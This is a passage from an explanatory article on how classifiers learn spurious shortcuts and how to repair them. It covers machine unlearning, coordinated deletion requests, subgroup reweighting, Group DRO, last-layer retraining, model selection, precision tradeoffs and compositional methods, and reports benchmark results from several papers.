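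On the portraits, the researchers scored each retrained model on how closely its accuracy on every subgroup matched the original model's, with higher scores for closer matches. Plain retraining scored 93.8 and reweighted retraining 99.3. A third method, which concentrates on whichever subgroup the model currently handles worst, scored only 77.5. That doesn't necessarily mean the third method was less accurate, because improving on the original model's accuracy for a subgroup also lowers the score.

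De Min and colleagues also developed MIU, which edits a model without fully retraining it. They report that MIU combined with reweighting outperformed three existing editing methods on the portraits, Waterbirds and a dataset of faces.

Editing a model can affect people whose data nobody asked to delete. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attempts to make CLIP forget young women in the celebrity portraits. In three sizes of CLIP, the resulting changes in accuracy followed gender rather than age. In CLIP's embeddings, young women were closer to older women (a similarity of 0.945) than to young men (0.885), so an edit aimed at young women was likely to affect older women too.

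Kwon, Kim and colleagues also report, in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, that unlearning can become much less effective when a model has learned spurious correlations, a problem they call "shortcut unlearning". Deletion may protect minorities less well than others. Wei et al. (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, found at least 20% more leakage of private information for minority records after language models had supposedly forgotten them.

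A right to deletion also gives outsiders some of the access that an omission attack requires. Each person can remove only their own records, but people can act together. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, imagine a guild of romance novelists whose members vote to withdraw all their books from a language model. People can also see how earlier deletions changed the model before deciding whether to delete their own data.

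Cianfarani and Cohen prove that people who coordinate their deletion requests can damage a model more than people acting separately, and that requesters who react to each update can do more damage than those who choose their requests in advance. In their image experiments, requests chosen to reduce accuracy clearly did more harm than random ones. These results describe a worst case, since most people who ask for deletion aren't trying to damage the model, and unlearning methods are not yet ready for large-scale use.

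### Checking what is missing

Barash and colleagues point out that a developer who knows how large the dataset should be may notice that records are missing. But an attacker who can also add or copy records could keep the total constant. The two versions of Waterbirds, for instance, are the same size, although one has no counterexamples. Counting the records in each subgroup would reveal the difference.

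Subgroup counts work only for attributes that somebody has labelled. A developer could also give each item an identifier, record its source, and store the list separately from the data. Comparing the list with the dataset before training would reveal any later deletion, even of 20 digits with nothing obvious in common, but not the legal documents that a participant withheld before anyone made the list. The papers on removal attacks test neither check, and Barash and colleagues leave defences to future research.

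For lawful deletion, the reweighting method from De Min and colleagues is the closest to a tested defence, because it compares subgroup counts before and after the deletion and corrects for the difference. It needs a subgroup label for every record, which may mean storing sensitive information, such as ethnicity, about people who care about their privacy.

Counts can't show whether accuracy has fallen. Jagielski and colleagues suggest testing the model on a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, but they did not try this. The test also requires developers to know which subgroups an attacker might choose, and deletion requests could shrink the validation set.

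## How well the failures can be repaired

When deletion requests shrink a subgroup, giving its remaining records more weight can restore much of its influence. Most repairs for shortcuts also give more weight to scarce examples, so they need at least a few counterexamples to the shortcut in the training data. Only a few methods try to work without any.

### Giving counterexamples more influence

In the original 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, each matching subgroup has 475 pictures and each mismatched one has 25. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each picture so that all four subgroups count equally. A cow on sand gets a weight of 10 and a cow on grass a weight of about 0.53, so each subgroup counts as much as 250 pictures. With $k$ subgroups and an average loss of $R_g$ on subgroup $g$, training then minimises

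$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g=1}^{k} R_g(\theta).$$

Resampling has the same objective as reweighting, but draws pictures from each subgroup equally often instead of changing their weights. Subsampling keeps 25 pictures from each subgroup and discards the other 900. That wastes data, but it worked much better than reweighting for a large network on the celebrity portraits.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever subgroup currently has the highest loss:

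$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} R_g(\theta).$$

In practice, the algorithm uses every subgroup at each step but gives more weight to those with high losses. If the network memorises its counterexamples, every subgroup's training loss approaches zero and the method has nothing left to correct. Developers therefore penalise large network weights strongly or stop training early. They can also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each subgroup's loss, where $n_g$ is its number of examples and $C$ is a constant they choose, because the network usually generalises worse on small subgroups.

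These methods need a subgroup label for every training example, but Just Train Twice does not. It trains a first model, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. If the first model classified animals by background, its errors would be the 50 counterexamples, and a weight of 19 would make them count as much as the other 950 pictures together. But if the first model trains for too long, it may memorise the counterexamples and make no errors on them.

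Just Train Twice doesn't need subgroup labels for training, but it may still depend on them for choosing the training time and the weight. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list its worst-group accuracy on the celebrity portraits as 81.1% when the validation set has subgroup labels and 40.6% when it has none.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only a network's last layer, which combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. Developers first train the whole network in the standard way, then retrain the last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every subgroup, preferably examples the network has not seen before.

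Luo and colleagues report that this method reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst subgroup of Waterbirds, compared with 73.2% for standard training. On the celebrity portraits it reached 88.3%, compared with 44.6%. The frozen layers must therefore have already represented the core feature well enough to classify most of the rare examples. The original last layer gave that feature too little weight, so the spurious attribute outweighed it. In the two-weight model with $B = 2$, training without counterexamples gives the animal a weight of 0.2 and the background a weight of 0.4. Retraining those weights on balanced data changes them to 1 and 0 without changing either feature.

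The networks in these experiments may not have learned the core feature from the biased data. They usually start from pretrained weights, so they may have learned to recognise birds before they saw the biased photographs. Retraining the last layer also does not fully repair the failure for every missing subgroup. In BREEDS, it closed only part of the gap.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 models. They gave every method, including standard training, the same search over settings, so that none benefited from more careful tuning.

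Their main comparison assumes that developers have no attribute labels in the training or validation data. Methods designed to balance subgroups therefore balance only the classes. They would give equal weight to cows and camels, for example, regardless of which ones were on grass. The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the methods. Classifier retraining, like Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains the last part of the network on balanced data.

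| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity portraits | CheXpert | MNLI | Living-17 | Average, all 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 66.8% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 65.4% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
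| Deep Feature Reweighting | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Deep Feature Reweighting has the highest average, but its gains come from only four datasets: Waterbirds, the portraits, CheXpert and a collection of X-rays from several hospitals. On the other eight, it does slightly worse than standard training on average. Its 89.0% on Waterbirds may also be partly due to the balanced backgrounds in that dataset's validation set. If the researchers retrained the last layer on validation data, as is usual for this method, balancing the classes would have balanced the backgrounds too.

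To find out which part of a network benefits from rebalancing, researchers separately balanced the training of the feature-extracting layers and the final classifier. They then averaged the change in worst-group accuracy over datasets with the same main type of shift.

| Main type of shift | Balancing the feature-extracting layers | Balancing the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
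| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attributes absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gain of 8.1 points under spurious correlation supports the idea that networks often learn the core feature but give it too little weight. Under class imbalance, the final classifier favours the common label, and rebalancing can correct that too. With attribute imbalance, only the feature-extracting layers benefited, and only slightly. With attributes absent from training, neither change helped, because reweighting the available examples cannot supply information about an attribute that none of them has.

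### Choosing a model without choosing the shortcut

Training produces many candidate models, since developers can stop at different times and use different settings. A repair helps little if developers then select a candidate that still relies on the shortcut. The table shows how far the chosen model's worst-group accuracy fell below the best candidate's for four of the selection rules that Yang and colleagues compared.

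| Selection rule | CheXpert | Celebrity portraits | MetaShift | Average, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | −0.4 | −5.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | −1.3 | −4.4 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Highest overall AUC | −10.4 | −12.2 | −3.2 | −8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −30.9 | −18.6 | −1.9 | −15.0 |

Choosing models by overall accuracy lowered results by 30.9 points on CheXpert, where one label is much rarer than the other and a model can score well while doing poorly on it. The loss was only 1.9 points on MetaShift, which has no marked class imbalance. Choosing by worst-class accuracy needs only the ordinary labels, and across all the methods tested it gave results within about two points of selection with subgroup labels.

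Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy works less well if the shortcut misleads equally in both classes. In the earlier calculation with two noisy measurements, using the background as well as the animal raised accuracy in both classes but lowered it on the mismatched subgroups. A developer who selected this way, on a validation set with the training proportions, would therefore choose the model that used the background. Even with this selection rule, Just Train Twice remained less accurate than standard training on the benchmark's portraits, so the rule can't fix every method.

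### The cost in precision

A classifier's precision, the share of its positive answers that are right, can fall when its accuracy on the rare class rises. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One classifier detects 30 of them and wrongly flags 38 healthy patients, so its precision is about 44%. Another detects 42 and wrongly flags 152, so its precision is about 22%.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
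|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on patients with the disease | 60% | 84% |
| Accuracy on healthy patients | 96% | 84% |
| Precision of a positive answer | 44% | 22% |

The second classifier has much better worst-class accuracy, but almost four in five of its positive predictions are wrong. Yang and colleagues found the same tradeoff in trained models. On the datasets they examined, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, although they had higher average accuracy on data with balanced subgroups.

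Which classifier is better depends on what happens after a positive answer. Finding 12 more patients may be worth 114 more false alarms if a doctor can quickly rule out each one, but probably not if each positive answer leads to surgery. A repair that developers judge only by worst-group accuracy can therefore make a system worse to use.

### With only eight counterexamples

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested several repairs under much harsher conditions than most benchmarks. In eight of its nine tests, each rare subgroup had only eight of the 800 training images and two validation images. The ninth used Follicles, a small medical dataset with less extreme proportions. The researchers trained each network from random weights and then tried to repair it.

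Two of the methods look for a direction $v$ in a network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious attribute. If $a$ is an image's list of features and $v$ has length 1, projection replaces it with

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)a + vv^\top z,$$

where $I$ leaves a list unchanged and $z$ is the average list for images without the cue. This gives every image the same value along $v$ and leaves the other directions alone. It can also remove useful information if the core feature partly shares that direction. A related method fine-tunes the network with a penalty for reacting to changes along $v$.

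Counterfactual knowledge distillation instead makes new training images with a counterfactual explainer, which alters an image until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the correct label has not changed, as when only a watermark has become bolder, the method adds the altered image to the training set as a counterexample with its original label.

Averaged over the nine tests, the results with correct subgroup labels were as follows.

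| Repair | Average accuracy across subgroups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Projection | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalty on the cue's direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

These conditions particularly disadvantaged Deep Feature Reweighting. To give every method the same data, the researchers retrained the last layer on images the network had already trained on, usually just 32. The network had often memorised these images, so retraining had almost no loss to reduce. But on Follicles, where 93 images per subgroup were available, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the highest of any repair on that dataset.

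The distillation results are probably too favourable. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but the study used a network trained on balanced data, with many more examples from the rare subgroups than the other methods had. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop the distillation method. The method's advantage still suggests that new counterexamples can help more than reusing the same eight, if someone can label the new ones correctly.

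With two validation images from a rare subgroup, a model's measured accuracy on that subgroup can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time has a one in four chance of getting both images right, so a search over many settings will often find a model that looks perfect by luck. Follicles had more validation images from its rare subgroups than the other tests, but the reproducibility study still selected a projection model with 76.6% average accuracy across subgroups. Changing one setting would have given 81.1%.

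Subgroup labels were also hard to obtain automatically. SpRAy, the tool that groups heatmaps, produced usable labels in only five of the nine tests, even after the researchers sorted many clusters by hand. In one test, only 20% of the images it assigned to a rare subgroup belonged there.

### Balancing the wrong subgroups

Developers often know some attributes, such as a patient's sex, but not the one the classifier is using. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of balancing the data by a known attribute that did not cause the failure.

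They built four datasets with the same structure. In the X-ray version, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the spurious attribute was the presence of a pacemaker, which matched the label in 95% of images from one sex and 80% from the other. A network that relied on pacemakers could therefore have different accuracy for men and women even though sex was not the cue. Chest drains had a similar effect in earlier work, where they explained most of a difference between the sexes.

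The researchers then tried Group DRO and resampling with different definitions of the subgroups. The table averages both methods over all four datasets. The accuracies are for the two groups defined by the second attribute, which is sex in the X-rays.

| Subgroups used for the repair | Accuracy, worse-off group | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
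| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Balancing by pacemaker and label would reduce the difference between men and women here, because balancing pacemakers within each label weakens the cue that caused it. Balancing by sex would not, because the dataset already had equal numbers of men and women, with fluid equally common in both. The small losses in the table are within the variation between runs. However, across all four methods they tested, Alloula and colleagues found that grouping by the second attribute reduced overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

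They explain the results by how closely each repair can bring the training proportions to those of the balanced test. By their measure, the distance between the two was 0.527 before any repair. Grouping by the second attribute left it unchanged, grouping by the spurious attribute and label reduced it to 0.113, and grouping by all three reduced it to zero. A developer who doesn't know the relevant attributes can't calculate this distance, but can at least ask whether the proposed balancing would break the suspected correlation.

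Performance declined when more than 10% of the subgroup labels were wrong, but both methods still did better than standard training. Splitting the right subgroups into smaller ones made little difference, so developers who are unsure which of several recorded attributes matters may be safer dividing the data by all of them than leaving one out.

### Pruning and generating examples

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (2025), Mulchandani and Kim argue that a network learns a spurious correlation mainly from a small part of the examples that contain the cue, and they remove that part before training. This can preserve much more data than subsampling, and developers don't need to know which examples contain the cue. But pruning doesn't add pictures of a missing subgroup. If every cow in the collection stands on grass, there will still be no cows on sand after pruning.

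Luo and colleagues add generated images to the training data, without using subgroup labels. Their method sorts each class's training images into clusters and fine-tunes an image generator to produce images for each cluster. It then generates as many new images as the original training set contains, mostly for rare clusters. It also retrains the classifier's last layer on a second set of generated images, balanced across clusters.

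On the celebrity portraits, this raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 85.7%, while average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5%. These scores are close to those of methods that use subgroup labels. However, the clusters come from existing images of each class, so the method can make more pictures like the few cows on sand in a training set, but if there are none, it has no cluster to generate them from.

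### Combinations absent from training

Compositional risk minimisation, the method developed by Mahajan and colleagues, aims at exactly this case. It assumes that the animal and the background each contribute a separate term to the probability of an image:

$$p(x \mid y, a) \propto \exp\left(-E_1(x,y) - E_2(x,a)\right),$$

where $y$ is the label, $a$ is the attribute, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are functions, called energies, that measure how badly the image fits each of them. If camels on grass are missing, the other three subgroups determine their distribution:

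$$\begin{aligned}\log p(x \mid \text{camel, grass}) ={}& \log p(x \mid \text{camel, sand}) - \log p(x \mid \text{cow, sand}) \\ &+ \log p(x \mid \text{cow, grass}) + \text{constant}.\end{aligned}$$

Adding the difference between a camel and a cow on sand to a cow on grass replaces the cow with a camel. In the earlier example with four round clouds of points, the centres of the three available subgroups are $(-1,-1)$ for camels on sand, $(1,-1)$ for cows on sand and $(1,1)$ for cows on grass. Subtracting the second centre from the first and adding the third gives $(-1,1)$, the centre of the missing cloud for camels on grass.

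The method trains a network to predict the label and the attribute together, without having to model whole images. The network has a separate score for each and an adjustment for every combination in training. The method then uses the training images to calculate the adjustment for the missing combination, treats all combinations as equally likely, and adds up the probabilities for each label. Using the adjustments learned in training instead of calculated ones lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.7% to 55.7%.

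The researchers tested the method by removing one subgroup at a time from the training and validation sets of existing benchmarks. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over these removals. Logit correction adjusts a model's scores for how common each subgroup was in training.

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Logit correction | Compositional method | Compositional method, nothing removed |
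|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity portraits | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

The compositional method did best on all five datasets, though its lead over logit correction was only two to five points on four of them. Its average on MNLI also includes a poor result. When Mahajan and colleagues removed the most damaging subgroup, their method scored only 31.0%, compared with 19.7% for another method that adjusts a model's scores. On NICO++, a collection of photographs in which some combinations were already absent, it scored 40.3% and standard training 35.3%, but the results varied considerably between runs.

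The method needs an attribute label for every training example, and the examples within each subgroup must look the same in training and in use. It also assumes that animal and background contribute separate terms, which may be false, for instance if camels behave differently on grass. The researchers also prove that each missing combination must follow from the available ones by additions and subtractions like those above. If training contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, every such calculation gives "cow" and "grass" the same weight. A camel on grass needs a weight of 0 for "cow" and 1 for "grass", so the method can't reconstruct it.

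When both kinds of counterexample are missing, information about which feature matters has to come from outside the training set. Liu and colleagues get it from a broader category, which for Waterbirds is "bird". They use CLIP to find the parts of each image associated with that category, then use those parts to separate the network's features into relevant and irrelevant ones. Only the relevant features contribute to the final prediction. They report that this outperformed earlier methods, especially when the test included new subgroups, and it required no subgroup labels. But naming the broader category can't separate two cues that both belong to the bird, such as its shape and a colour that happens to correlate with the label.

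### Collecting the missing examples

Collecting real examples avoids most of these assumptions. Several experiments in earlier sections measured how much a classifier improved when researchers supplied examples from missing or under-represented subgroups.

| Experiment | Examples supplied | Share of original training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on mismatched backgrounds (Liu and colleagues) | 240 | 5% | Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.4% to 64.9% |
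| Harmless sentences with trigger words (Li and Liu) | 1,000 | 1.3% | False positives fell from 24.8% to 10.6% |
| Harmless passages with identity words (Dixon and colleagues) | 4,620 | 3.6% | False-positive gap fell by 29% |
| Sentence pairs with swapped words (Zhang, Baldridge and He) | About 12,000 | 3% | PAWS accuracy rose from 33.5% to 85.0% |

In these experiments, examples numbering 1% to 5% of the original training set were enough for a substantial improvement, but no experiment eliminated the failures or tested for the smallest number that would work. The necessary share can be larger, since in the chest X-ray experiments, accuracy for the under-represented sex still improved significantly when its share rose from a quarter to a half.

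New examples also make the other repairs more effective. The 240 bird pictures raised worst-group accuracy only to 64.9% under standard training, but retraining the last layer on balanced data can raise it to around 90%. In the removal tests by Mahajan and colleagues, Group DRO averaged 42.3% on Waterbirds when one subgroup was missing and 87.3% when all four were present.

Even the compositional method scored 1.3 to 16 points higher on each of the five datasets in the table when no subgroup was missing from the training data. Some of the removed subgroups were large, so these gains don't show how much a few new examples would help. They do suggest that a developer who can collect real examples should not rely on the compositional method as a substitute.

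Some of the new examples should go into the validation and test sets. Fifty examples of a subgroup would reveal most of the large failures in these experiments, but they are too few to distinguish two similar repairs, because a measured accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about seven percentage points.
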